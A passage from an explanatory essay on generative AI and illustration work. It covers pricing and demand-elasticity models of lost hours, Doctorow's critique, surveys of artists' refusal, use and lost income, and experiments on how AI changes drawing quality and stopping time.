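A post on the illustrators' blog Muddy Colors describes a related worry, which its author credits to a colleague, that generated images could wipe out the low-budget assignments on which illustrators start their careers. Some publishers can't afford normal rates, so they hire beginners, who get a modest fee and some experience. These publishers are the most likely to use a generator, because they were never paying for the quality of an experienced illustrator.

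The profession would lose more than the fees. In the best-of-n model, a generator is worth about twice as much to an artist with twice the judgement, and Schön thought that good judgement took years to acquire. If illustrators develop it partly through low-paid jobs, publishers who give those jobs to a generator will eventually have fewer people able to direct one well. No single publisher has much reason to prevent this, because the beginners it trains may go on to work for its competitors.

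Beginners can also learn through art school, personal projects or software that gives critiques, but these don't pay and some cost money, so they suit people who can afford to work for nothing. The blog has no figures showing that the cheap assignments are disappearing faster than others.

Doctorow instead expects employers to replace highly paid workers, arguing that AI isn't worth its price otherwise. He says technology companies especially want to get rid of experienced programmers, who are expensive and push back against management. These programmers are also the most likely to notice subtle errors. The two predictions can both be true because they concern different buyers. A company with a large payroll saves most by cutting senior staff, while a tiny publisher with no staff to cut saves the fee for a single cover.

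Doctorow also worries about experienced workers who keep their jobs. His book cites a study in The Lancet that found that endoscopists who routinely used AI to interpret colonoscopies lost skill. Drawing is very different from finding polyps, but an illustrator who stops drawing hands because the software does them could lose the ability to spot mistakes in generated ones.

### How a tool can help each artist and still shrink the profession

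Artists can lose work even when employers do nothing wrong. Suppose 100 illustrators each work 40 hours a week. A picture takes ten hours and costs $500, so they earn $50 an hour, and clients buy 400 pictures a week. Then a tool cuts the time per picture to five hours with no change in quality.

The first illustrator to adopt the tool still charges $500 and earns $100 an hour. Others follow and undercut one another until a picture costs $250. Illustrators who use the tool then earn $50 an hour again, and those who don't earn $25. Given what the others are doing, each illustrator is better off using the tool, but none of them earns more per hour than before the tool arrived.

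Whether there is still enough work for all 100 depends on the demand elasticity, written here as e. Let A be the factor by which the tool raises output per hour, so A = 2 in this example. If the price falls in proportion, to 1/A of what it was, and the elasticity is the same at every price, clients buy A^e times as many pictures. Each picture takes 1/A of the former time. Therefore:

hours after ÷ hours before = A^e × (1/A) = A^(e − 1)

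| Demand elasticity | Pictures bought per week | Hours of work, relative to before | Hours if 40% of clients then make their own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 566 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 800 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1,131 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy more pictures but not enough to make up for the time saved, and there is full-time work for 71 of the 100 illustrators. At an elasticity of 1, total hours stay the same. At 1.5, there is full-time work for 141 people.

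The last column adds the possibility that customers do without the worker, which ordinary labour-saving tools rarely allow. A faster brush helps only people who can paint, but a client can type a prompt. If 40% of clients leave, the profession loses work even at an elasticity of 1.5, because hours fall to 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85 of their original level. Hours would stay the same only at an elasticity of about 1.74.

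A tool that saves more time enlarges these effects in both directions. Kawa cut his hours per book by 85%, so A is about 6.7. If every illustrator did the same and prices fell to match, total hours would fall to about 39% of their former level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise to about 2.6 times that level at 1.5, not counting any loss of clients.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the whole saving goes to clients. If illustrators could all keep charging $500, clients would go on buying 400 pictures a week. Working hours would halve, but hourly pay would double to $100, so the profession's total income would stay at $200,000 a week. All 100 people could then work 20 hours a week for the same money, or 50 could work full time for twice as much while the others left. If 40% of clients also went away, hours would fall to 30% of their original level and total income to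 60%.

Illustrators may keep part of the saving. At a price of about $354 and a demand elasticity of 1.5, their hours would fall by 16% but their total income would rise by 19%. Fewer hours therefore don't always mean less income, although the gain may go to the illustrators who keep their jobs.

Prices can also fall by more than the time saved, which is closer to what Crabapple and Merchant fear. If people who could not draw well enough before start competing for the same commissions, the price might drop to $125. At an elasticity of 0.5, clients would buy 800 pictures and the profession would still have 4,000 hours of work a week. Artists would earn $25 an hour, half the old rate, but a count of jobs would not show this loss.

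The 40% figure is only an illustration, and it assumes that the clients who leave bought as much as the average client. If they are mostly small publishers who together buy 15% of the pictures, the 1.41 becomes 1.20, and the profession as a whole still grows. The jobs that disappear in that case are the ones Muddy Colors describes, so total work can grow while beginners lose the jobs that would have got them started.

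No elasticity in the table comes from the illustration market either. Elasticity may be low for commissioned work, because most clients don't want pictures for their own sake. If an illustrator's fee makes up 10% of the cost of a book, halving the fee cuts that cost by only 5%. Even if the elasticity of demand for books is 2 and publishers pass on the whole saving, sales rise by only about 10%. The elasticity for the illustrations is then about 0.15, and the hours fall to about 55% of their former level. Publishers could also respond in other ways, such as putting 40 pictures in a book that used to have 15, which would raise both figures.

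### Replies to the objection

Supporters of the tools can reply that a calculation based on existing clients leaves out new ones. Someone who opens a café, self-publishes a novel or designs a board game may be unable to afford an illustrator at $500 but might hire one at $250. If there are many such people, the elasticity could be well above 1. But the same people can now generate a picture for almost nothing, so the number of images may grow enormously without any increase in the number that people pay artists to make.

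Many generated images replace nobody's work. Doctorow mentions a group of friends who play Dungeons & Dragons online and use software to illustrate each session. They would never have hired an illustrator, and he considers it harmless fun. The number of generated images is therefore a poor measure of lost work, which has to be estimated from data on jobs and earnings.

Another reply is that work changes rather than disappears. Prospect's *Will AI make artists obsolete?* describes the composer Holly Herndon, who released a tool called Holly+ that lets other performers sing in her voice. At TED in 2022, the singer Pher performed a duet with himself, using one microphone for his own baritone and another that turned his singing into Herndon's voice, while she stood silent on stage. A singer could in principle earn money when others perform in her voice. But this suits artists whose voice or style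 other people already want to use, which excludes most beginners. Herndon has also pointed out that someone might perform as her without permission.

Doctorow accepts part of this reply. The centaurs he describes hand chores to machines and keep their jobs, and he does not object to artists using prompts to find ideas or variations, since the final work is still theirs. He thinks workers need bargaining power to secure that arrangement, and he looks more to labour law than to new copyrights to provide it. His disagreement with supporters of co-creation is therefore mostly about who will get to work this way.

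Critics also dispute Doctorow's view of the technology. He calls AI a word-guessing program and expects a financial crash to reveal how little it can do. Miessler's *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025) argues that Doctorow misunderstands what AI is and where it is heading, and compares him to the economist Paul Krugman, who played down the internet in the 1990s. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his account of how employers treat workers. It objects that evidence about who controls AI does not show how capable AI will become, and that he ignores research showing steady improvement.

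The critics have the stronger argument on this point. The extra fingers that Crabapple mentioned in 2022 are much less common in the output of current generators. Doctorow recalls that trained musicians once refused to accept sampling, or building new music from pieces of old recordings, as music. He is open to finding that he was similarly wrong about the quality of AI art, though he "wouldn't give odds on it".

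If Doctorow does underrate AI, that doesn't strengthen the case for artists as collaborators. He claims that employers replace people with software that can't do the job, which gives employers a reason to stop, since their products will suffer. They lose that reason if the software can do the job, and the publisher in the pricing example would offer the illustrator even less. Better software would also make fewer mistakes, so employers would need fewer people to check it, and even the reverse centaur's job might not last.

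The crash Doctorow expects offers artists little comfort either. He predicts that many AI companies will fail and switch off their largest models, leaving nobody trained to do the jobs those models had taken over. But he also expects free models that run on an ordinary laptop to survive and keep improving, and image editing is one of their uses. Stable Diffusion already runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. A publisher used to making its own covers with AI could therefore keep doing so after the crash instead of hiring illustrators again.

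## What working artists say about the tools

Doctorow and Crabapple argue mostly from what employers stand to gain. Trade associations and researchers have also asked artists which tools they use, what their clients and employers demand, and how much work they have lost. In one survey, 85% of the artists never used generative AI at work, while in another, more than half of the creative workers used it. The share who said they had lost work or income to AI ranges from 12% to 58%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between trades and countries, but much of it comes from whom the researchers reached and how they worded the question.

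### Why many artists refuse

Some of the artists who refuse generative tools have tried them. One illustrator and painter told Jiang and colleagues that they had experimented with Midjourney while it was still in testing, but stopped when they learned that the developers had used artists' work without permission. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, the award-winning children's illustrator Chris Haughton could get Midjourney to make a squirrel in his own style, and the cover of his 2010 book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one dataset.

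Permission and payment would satisfy only some of these artists. The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creative workers in October 2025. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* that 61.6% wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and another 26.6% wanted such training prohibited in principle. A third said they could not agree to any of the revenue-sharing methods the League asked about. Among British photographers in an Association of Photographers survey, described in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 98.4% wanted compensation for past use of their pictures, but 89.9% had no interest in licensing them as training data. A generator trained only on licensed pictures might win over fewer artists than the arguments about consent suggest.

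Other artists object to how the tools affect the work. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. One said in 2022 that AI doesn't observe anything. When she draws a forest, she bases it on a place she has been, with its angle of light and weight of air, whereas a generator works out what a forest "statistically looks like". Her argument is strongest against one-shot generation, because an artist who gives the program her own sketch of that forest and repaints the result puts some of her observation into the image.

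An illustrator and designer in the survey by Jiang and colleagues gave up on the tools simply because they never produced usable still images or animations. That reason weakens as the software improves. In 2022 many of the Chinese painters dismissed AI pictures as garbage or worthless collages. By 2023 several admitted that the pictures had improved, and one was saving generated comic characters for their colour schemes.

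Refusing to use AI can also help artists get work. A scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors blacklist people who use it. A comics artist said that many clients came partly because the artist doesn't use generative AI, and a digital artist said that most conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints had gained customers since generated pictures became common.

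The same suspicion burdens artists who never use the tools. One artist now records the making of most pieces as proof, after seeing others falsely accused. In spring 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 creators. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, in 24% of cases clients were asking creators to prove that they had not used AI.

Some artists refuse because they don't want to help a competitor that learned from their pictures. One of the Chinese painters said in 2022 that AI that borrowed from her drawings without asking was "stealing my future opportunities". One artist's refusal does little to stop this. In the earlier example of 100 illustrators whose tool halves the time per picture, those who keep working by hand end up earning half as much per hour as before. So refusal protects an artist's income only if buyers will pay extra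 for handmade work, or if artists refuse together. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38% worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a union or similar body.

### Do artists want to be augmented?

Jiang and colleagues collected answers from 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media and had to show evidence, such as a portfolio, that they worked professionally. Three quarters of the artists made their living mainly from their art, and more than half lived in the United States.

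Nearly all of them (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Most (85%) never used it at work in any form, and 88% never used it to make images. But 45% came across AI-generated images at work every day and another 25% every week, partly because clients sent them. One 3D artist who doesn't use image generators still had to develop ideas from pictures that clients had generated.

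Of the artists, 80% felt that they competed with AI, 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% thought it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Fewer (54%) said it had reduced their income, while 43% were neutral. Deadlines had become shorter for 33% and had not changed for 65%.

About a third of respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged AI use, about a third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and 32% reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers who expected the tools to save time. One boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although every department that had tried it found it worse at some tasks. An animator and illustrator said the encouragement was strong enough to feel like an order. Discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and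 reputation. One illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban, while advertising clients were laxer. A freelancer in publishing can therefore often refuse to use AI with few consequences, while a salaried designer with nominally more job security may have less say over how the work gets done.

Jiang and colleagues write that people who talk about AI "augmenting" workers should consider whether workers want to be augmented. They urge researchers who design software for artists to put less effort into better generators and to take seriously the wish to do without them.

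Supporters of human-AI collaboration normally judge augmentation by the quality of the picture or the time it took, and overlook whether the artist enjoys the work. By those measures, an illustrator who makes better pictures but spends her days retouching instead of drawing is augmented, even if she took the job to draw. Crabapple made the same complaint when she objected to treating art as a chore.

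Supporters of the tools could answer, correctly, that clients pay for pictures and not for the illustrator's enjoyment. But that defends the centaur approach only on productivity, and supporters can't also claim it is best for artists without asking them. A better answer is that people's preferences change once they have used the tools for a while, and the interviews in China give this some support.

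The survey's results, including the 85% figure, can't be generalized to all artists. The first author, a professional illustrator, spread the questionnaire through a personal network on sites such as Bluesky and Tumblr. The invitation described a study of how AI affects the workplace, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted people with strong complaints. About two thirds of the respondents identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. Jiang and colleagues argue that these groups may have more to lose, because art can offer a living to people who face discrimination or barriers in ordinary employment. Their views are worth knowing for that reason.

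### Where Chinese painters drew the line

In 2021, Meng and colleagues began interviewing 11 professional and six hobbyist digital painters, aged 19 to 34. They asked the same questions each year, and 14 of the 17 painters were still taking part in 2025. The interviews started before prompt-driven image generators became widely available, so they record opinions as they formed, without relying on memory.

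In 2021 one painter typed silly prompts into AI for fun. By 2022 generated images were all over social media, and many of the painters turned against them. Between 2022 and 2024 several began using AI for particular tasks, such as reference images, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches to show clients. They kept the final choice, the corrections and their signature style for themselves.

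Workplaces did much to spread the use of AI among artists. One painter felt cornered in 2022 because his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat. Two years later he said that AI finished in a minute what took him ten days. He still thought his own pictures were better, "but that doesn't matter". He was using AI by then, although his opinion of the art it made had hardly changed.

By 2025 some painters had set firm limits on their use of AI. One professional used it for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layouts, but never for a character's face, because the face shows the character's expression and personality. If AI designed the face, she said, she would be "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". Drawing the faces herself also spared her the long corrections that Kawa had to make to generated ones, but she mainly wanted the picture to remain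 hers.

One hobbyist always drew the sketch by hand, let AI lay down the base colours, fixed whatever looked wrong and did the final details herself. She had always got stuck on colouring, so the software removed an obstacle and left her the parts she cared about. Her process is about as close to the centaur ideal as any in the study.

A design student who called AI images "visual gibberish" in 2022 went through his skills one by one in 2025, from composition to visual storytelling, and could no longer name one that AI lacked. He said he wasn't even angry, but didn't know where he fitted in.

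Professionals found that their limits did not protect their pay. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One illustrator said that one concept drawing a week had once counted as fast at her company, but with AI she could produce three or four a day. Her pay had stayed about the same, and clients asked for more options and revisions because she was quick. At that rate, a five-day week yields 15 to 20 drawings instead of one, so she earns roughly a fifteenth to a twentieth as much per drawing. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis similarly suggests that creative work may be taking more rounds and producing more output, and that demands on workers' time could rise before their pay adjusts.

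Both women used AI for a limited part of the job and kept the judgement for themselves. The hobbyist could decide what to do with the time she saved on colouring because she had no client who could demand more drawings, while someone else made that decision for the other woman.

The painters' view of the images went from curiosity in 2021 to contempt in 2022, and several were later surprised at how good the pictures had become. By 2025, six of the 14 were tired of images that looked too polished and too much alike. But the painters' worries about copyright and authorship lasted throughout, even among those who used AI daily, so better pictures may not be enough to end artists' objections.

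These accounts come from a small group in one country, recruited from people willing to be interviewed for five years. Chinese game studios and web publishers also put a high value on speed, which may have pushed their painters towards AI sooner than illustrators elsewhere. Still, Charlotte Bird's *Artists and AI* (2024), which Meng and colleagues discuss, describes a similar conflict, with artists caught between staying relevant in the market and keeping their artistic integrity. The artists Bird studied resisted the idea of AI as their creative equal, but market pressure led some to adopt it anyway.

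### Artists who use the tools willingly

Broader surveys find far more users. Gallup found that about one in four employees in artistic occupations use AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate and explore ideas, which is consistent with the case for fast feedback. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of creative workers use AI, with higher use among those who can "afford to take the risk". Adobe, which sells the tools, found that 86% of the largest group of creatives in its research thought AI had been good for their work.

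These results are consistent with the 85% who never use AI, because "creatives" covers many jobs besides illustration. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators* describes a survey by the Japan Illustration Association in which 76% of manga artists and 59% of illustrators disliked AI, while web and graphic designers tended to find it useful. A web designer can use a generated picture as one part of a page that still needs designing, whereas the picture is an illustrator's whole product.

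Artists who use AI willingly mostly give practical reasons. The survey by Jiang and colleagues included only a few, among them a designer who used ChatGPT to find marketing keywords and a 3D artist who had AI transcribe meetings. Others used Adobe's tools to extend a photograph or make something from a stock image. One Chinese painter gave AI a general idea and showed clients the resulting rough sketch, so they could discuss the direction before he drew anything. Another felt inspired by generated images in 2023, and a third said the first one that amazed her left her both scared and thrilled. The people who tested Artly, the critique program, also liked getting AI comments on work they had drawn themselves.

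Even campaigners against the current use of generative AI accept that some AI tools help artists. Five British bodies representing illustrators, photographers, writers, musicians and performers published a joint report in January 2026 that called for consent and payment. *Brave New World?*, a Creative Boom article about the report, grants that some tools help artists with practical tasks "when they support rather than substitute".

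Artists who use AI tools don't necessarily approve of them, however. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) summarises a survey in which creative workers were exhausted, anxious about the future and using AI tools they didn't trust. Counts of users don't distinguish between the painter who gave in to his group chat and the hobbyist who was glad of help with colouring. Income is a better test, and in the Nikkei survey 9% of creators said AI had raised their income in the past year, while 22% said it had lowered it.

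### How many have lost work

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026 and found that 46% had lost work because a client chose AI instead (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). The 2025 figure was 32%, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*). In 2024, the Society of Authors, a writers' body that also represents illustrators, found that a quarter of its illustrators had lost work to generative AI (The Bookseller, *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*).

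The 2026 survey also covered the jobs that remained. Of the illustrators, 62% had received briefs or mood boards from clients that included AI images, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. 31% had been pressured to accept lower fees, and 27% had been asked to work to shorter deadlines. Crabapple predicted in 2022 that correcting generated images would be most of the work left for illustrators. The 36% figure shows that such work is now common, but it doesn't measure how many of these jobs paid badly. Redrawing a client's AI image from scratch can also take as much skill as any other commission.

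| Survey | When | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | 2024 | Illustrators among 787 members | Lost work to AI | About 25% |
| Association of Illustrators | 2026 | 549 illustrators | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers | 2026 | About 600 photographers | Lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2025–26 | 378 visual artists | AI had reduced their income | 54% |
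| Nikkei and Freelance Association | 2026 | About 300 creators in Japan | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 22% |
| Freelance League of Japan | 2025 | 24,991 creative workers in Japan | Income fell by at least 10% because of AI | 12% |

The British trade bodies counted people who had lost work, while the Japanese surveys counted people whose income had fallen. An illustrator who loses one cover to AI but replaces it with equally paid work would appear in the British count but not the Japanese one.

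Suppose that AI takes each commission with probability p, independently of the others, and that an artist would otherwise have had n commissions. The chance of losing at least one is:

share who lost work = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If AI takes 2% of commissions, 26% of artists with 15 commissions each will have lost at least one. The share rises to 45% with 30 commissions each and 60% with 45. So a headline figure of 46% of artists losing work to AI could arise even if AI had taken only about 2% of jobs. Photographers could also be more likely than illustrators to report a loss just because they do more, smaller jobs, even if AI is no more of a threat to them.

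Actual losses are less evenly spread than that. Among British illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the past 12 months, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Their losses were probably larger and clearer than those of illustrators who couldn't name a sum, but the estimates still show that for a minority the loss is much greater than one job in fifty.

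The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* breaks down the 12% into 9.3% who lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% who lost more than half, so it leaves out creators who lost less than 10%. Nikkei's 22% covers falls of any size, which may explain part of the gap between the two Japanese figures. Nikkei also ran its survey about half a year later and reached far fewer people. With 300 respondents, chance alone can move such a result by about five percentage points either way.

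### How recruitment and wording shape the results

Random error is a smaller problem for this survey than who chose to answer it. About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 or so members responded, and 58% of them, about 350 people, had lost work. If none of the other 2,400 members had lost any, the true share would be about 12%. If all of them had, it would be about 92%. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but the survey can't show where.

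The Association of Illustrators began its survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, by listing harms such as reduced fees, shorter deadlines and the imitation of artists' styles. It asked readers to share the survey and explained that the results would support campaigning and talks with government. It said that answers from people unaffected by AI also mattered, but illustrators with a grievance had more reason to spend ten minutes on the form.

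A survey's result can change because different people answer it, even if the industry stays the same. In the 2026 survey, 60% of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, so about 42% of respondents must have been in the first group. If only 20% had been, the same rates would have produced an overall figure of about 41%. But a change in the size of this group can't explain the whole rise from 32% to 46%, because the 2026 figure would have been 36% even with nobody from the group.

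The wording of a question can also lead people towards an answer. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 78% of respondents to a survey by DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, agreed that AI-generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". The question mentions only faults and combines two of them, so someone who finds AI images repetitive but popular has no accurate way to answer. Separate, neutral questions about each fault might have produced different figures.

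None of these surveys asked artists in Britain and Japan the same question, so the effect of country is harder to assess. Japanese creators are not noticeably friendlier to the tools. In the Freelance League survey, 62.9% neither used AI nor planned to, and 88.6% considered it a serious threat to their livelihood. The difference between 12% and 46% probably comes more from what the surveys counted than from national attitudes, but the share due to each is unknown.

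### What artists can't see from where they stand

Artists report much more fear of AI than actual losses. In the Freelance League survey, about seven times as many people saw a serious threat as had lost a tenth or more of their income. *Key Findings*, from the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration, reports that British creative workers were also more pessimistic about the future than about their experience so far, and that the effects fall disproportionately on freelancers. Similar fears were already common in 2023, when The Japan Times described a May survey in which 58.5% of nearly 27,000 Japanese creators worried about losing their jobs. One had already lost a contract on the grounds that AI could make pictures instantly. Artists may be seeing early signs of losses that will appear later in income figures, or they may be reacting to the news, and opinion surveys aren't enough to determine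 which.

Artists also have trouble telling why they lost a job. Some clients say they have switched to AI, but others just stop calling. The Association of Illustrators warned against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and long-term cuts to creative budgets were also hurting its members. One illustrator interviewed in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* described reduced budgets, agencies that had lost contracts and publications that had closed, any of which could lose her a commission even if AI wasn't involved.

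In 2025, 58% of photographers surveyed had lost work to AI, and the average reported loss had risen from £14,400 to £34,900 in a year, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Yet respondents also said their income had risen by 10%. Both could be true if photographers measured their losses against work they would otherwise have won, or if a few very large losses raised the average. Members who did badly may also have left their association or been too discouraged to respond.

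Surveys of working artists would understate the damage if artists leave the profession, because those who left would no longer be counted and the average result among those who remain may improve. A costume designer and illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about plans to leave art for a doctorate in another field, and 6% of the creators in the Nikkei survey had decided to stop creative work or were considering it.

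Most of these surveys also record lost work without recording who got it. In the Nikkei survey, 40% of creators whose income had fallen blamed clients who replaced them with AI, while 24% blamed competitors who used it. If a commission goes to another illustrator who uses an image generator, the first artist has lost it to a centaur, but the job stays within the profession.

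## What AI does to the quality, speed and variety of art

When an illustrator loses a commission to a competitor who uses an image generator, the competitor may have charged less, worked faster or made a better picture. Artists' own reports can't separate these explanations, but researchers can do so in experiments by giving the tool to some artists and not others, then having judges score the pictures without knowing who used it.

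### A drawing scored every fifteen minutes

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in August and September 2024 with 219 artists recruited through Chinese social media, a freelancing site and art schools. Each artist drew two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. The artists' average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design, although the paper's abstract describes them as professional illustrators.

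Nobody used AI for the first illustration. For the second, the researchers gave 168 randomly chosen artists half an hour of instruction and access to Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney and designed for Chinese prompts. Of this group, 79% chose to use it. The other 51 worked without AI again, which showed how much speed and quality change between two drawings through practice or tiredness alone.

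The artists recorded their screens or desks as they worked, and the researchers took a snapshot from each recording every 15 minutes. Twelve experts, who were professors or had at least five years in the industry, scored the snapshots and finished illustrations from 0 to 100, with at least five experts scoring each image. They didn't know who had used AI, and no expert saw two stages of the same drawing. Recordings from 73 artists were missing or unusable, so the results on how quality developed come from the other 146.

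Artists who used Tiamat averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a level the same artists had needed an hour to reach on their first illustration. Their lead then shrank. By the one-hour mark, further improvement with AI was too small to distinguish from zero, while drawings made without it kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who worked for the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality was no longer statistically significant.

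Chen and colleagues explain this by what the artist does at each stage. A prompt produces a detailed picture almost at once, and the artist then adjusts details and tries other ideas, which doesn't necessarily make the picture better. An artist who draws by hand adds the detail herself, so the picture improves for as long as she keeps adding it.

### Why a flatter curve makes stopping early rational

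The artists could stop whenever they liked, and access to AI cut their working time by 24 minutes on average, according to a difference-in-differences estimate. Without AI, they most often worked up to the time limit. Many still did with AI, but a second cluster finished after about an hour, when quality levelled off.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an artist values each extra point of quality at v and each minute of her time at c, and let q(t) be the quality of the drawing after t minutes. She gains by continuing as long as:

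v × q′(t) > c

Here q′(t) is the number of points that the next minute will add. The decision depends on how fast the drawing is improving, not on how good it already is. AI raises q(t), but after the first burst it lowers q′(t), so the artist reaches her stopping point sooner. The scores below are invented but roughly follow the shape Chen and colleagues found.

| Minutes worked | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
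|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 20 | 34 | 45 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 78 |
| Score with AI | 53 | 62 | 67 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 79 |

Suppose a point is worth 5 yuan to the artist and 15 minutes of her time are worth 12. Without AI, every 15 minutes add at least 3 points, worth 15 yuan, so she works to the limit and scores 78. With AI, the 15 minutes after the first hour add only 1.5 points, worth 7.5 yuan, so she stops at 70. After subtracting the cost of her time, she gains 302 yuan with AI and 270 without it. The client gets a picture that is 8 points worse, even though AI gives a higher score for any given amount of working time. If the client insisted on 78 points, the artist would need 140 minutes with AI, only ten minutes less than without it.

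The artists' behaviour fits this rule. An artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had added 10 fewer points, and this relationship was nearly the same with and without AI. Artists seem to have traded time against quality much as before, while AI changed how much an extra 15 minutes could improve the work. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that AI makes artists care less.

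The size of the effect probably depends on the rewards. Every participant received 100 yuan, and eight prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan went to the best illustrations in each round. An artist who thought she had little chance of a prize gained nothing by scoring a few more points. An illustrator whose client can send a picture back, or whose next commission depends on this one, has more reason to keep working on it. Kawa, working on a professional book, spent most of his time finishing the generated pictures by hand. Jie Gong, one of the paper's authors, nevertheless expects the problem to reach beyond art. In HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), she argues that excellence will become harder to pursue because the technology makes it so efficient to stop early.

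### The finished pictures

On average, access to AI raised the quality of finished illustrations by 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen picture by an artist with access would be better than one by an artist without it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25), and the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations.

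Chen and colleagues compared each artist's two illustrations and found that, among artists with access to AI, 64% did better the second time and 36% did worse. Most of those who did worse had also worked for less time. The researchers conclude that for these artists the urge to stop early outweighed AI's help.

That conclusion goes further than the figures allow. Even without AI, an artist's two illustrations would differ in quality, because one passage may suit her better or she may have a bad afternoon. If AI had no effect and nothing else changed, about half of the artists would do worse on their second illustration, so 36% can't be the share whom AI harmed. Time and quality taken together are better evidence, and they differed significantly between the artists with access to AI and the control group (p = 0.005). This difference shows that AI changed how artists balanced the two, but not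 which artists would have done better without it.

AI also weakened the correlation between an artist's first and second scores. It was 0.43 in the control group, where the first score explained about 18% of the variation in the second, and 0.13 among artists who used AI, where it explained less than 2%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the generator does much of the drawing, so differences in drawing technique matter less and differences in ideas matter more. The judges scored originality and technical skill separately, but the correlations use only the overall scores, so they don't test this explanation directly. The correlation would also be lower if the generator sometimes produced a good picture by chance.

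Without AI, each extra ten minutes was associated with about 0.3 more points in the final score, but with AI, time and score were unrelated.

### Finding ideas and carrying them out

Tiamat was available throughout the drawing, so the experiment can't show which part of the work it helped with. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, tested ideation and implementation separately. In the experiment, 192 students at a Chinese university designed a poster promoting a small rural county, first developing ideas and sketches, then turning their preferred idea into a finished design. The researchers randomly gave them AI for ideation only, for implementation only, for both or for neither. The 84 design majors counted as trained designers. The tool was Stable Diffusion V1.1, an early and fairly weak generator.

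Three design professionals, who didn't know the purpose of the study, scored the work for novelty, relevance and complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end of ideation, AI had raised novelty by 76%, relevance by 24% and complexity by 97%, and design majors gained about as much as the other students. The percentages are large partly because the scores were low. Novelty averaged only 1.7 across all the students. Ideation took four to eight minutes longer with AI because students had to write prompts and look at the results. The researchers had expected it to be faster.

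The untrained students with AI continued to improve in the implementation stage. Design majors who got AI only at this stage took 57% longer (about 12 minutes) than those without it, and their work was not significantly more creative.

Hou and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 120 working designers, who made an advertisement for a farm product from a poor rural area. This time the tool was Midjourney V6.1, which produces much more coherent pictures. The table compares each group with designers who worked without AI.

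| AI available for | Novelty after ideation | Further change in novelty during implementation | Minutes on ideation | Minutes on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation only | +2.7 | −1.1 | +12.0 | −1.0 |
| Implementation only | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Both | +2.6 | −1.0 | +12.6 | +6.5 |

The negative figures in the third column mean that designers without AI partly caught up while finishing their work. Both groups that had AI for ideation still ended about 1.6 points ahead in novelty, the sum of the two novelty columns. The group with AI for both stages did no better than the group that used it only for ideas. Having AI only for implementation had one clear effect, which was to make implementation take 14.6 minutes longer. The differences in implementation time for the other two groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

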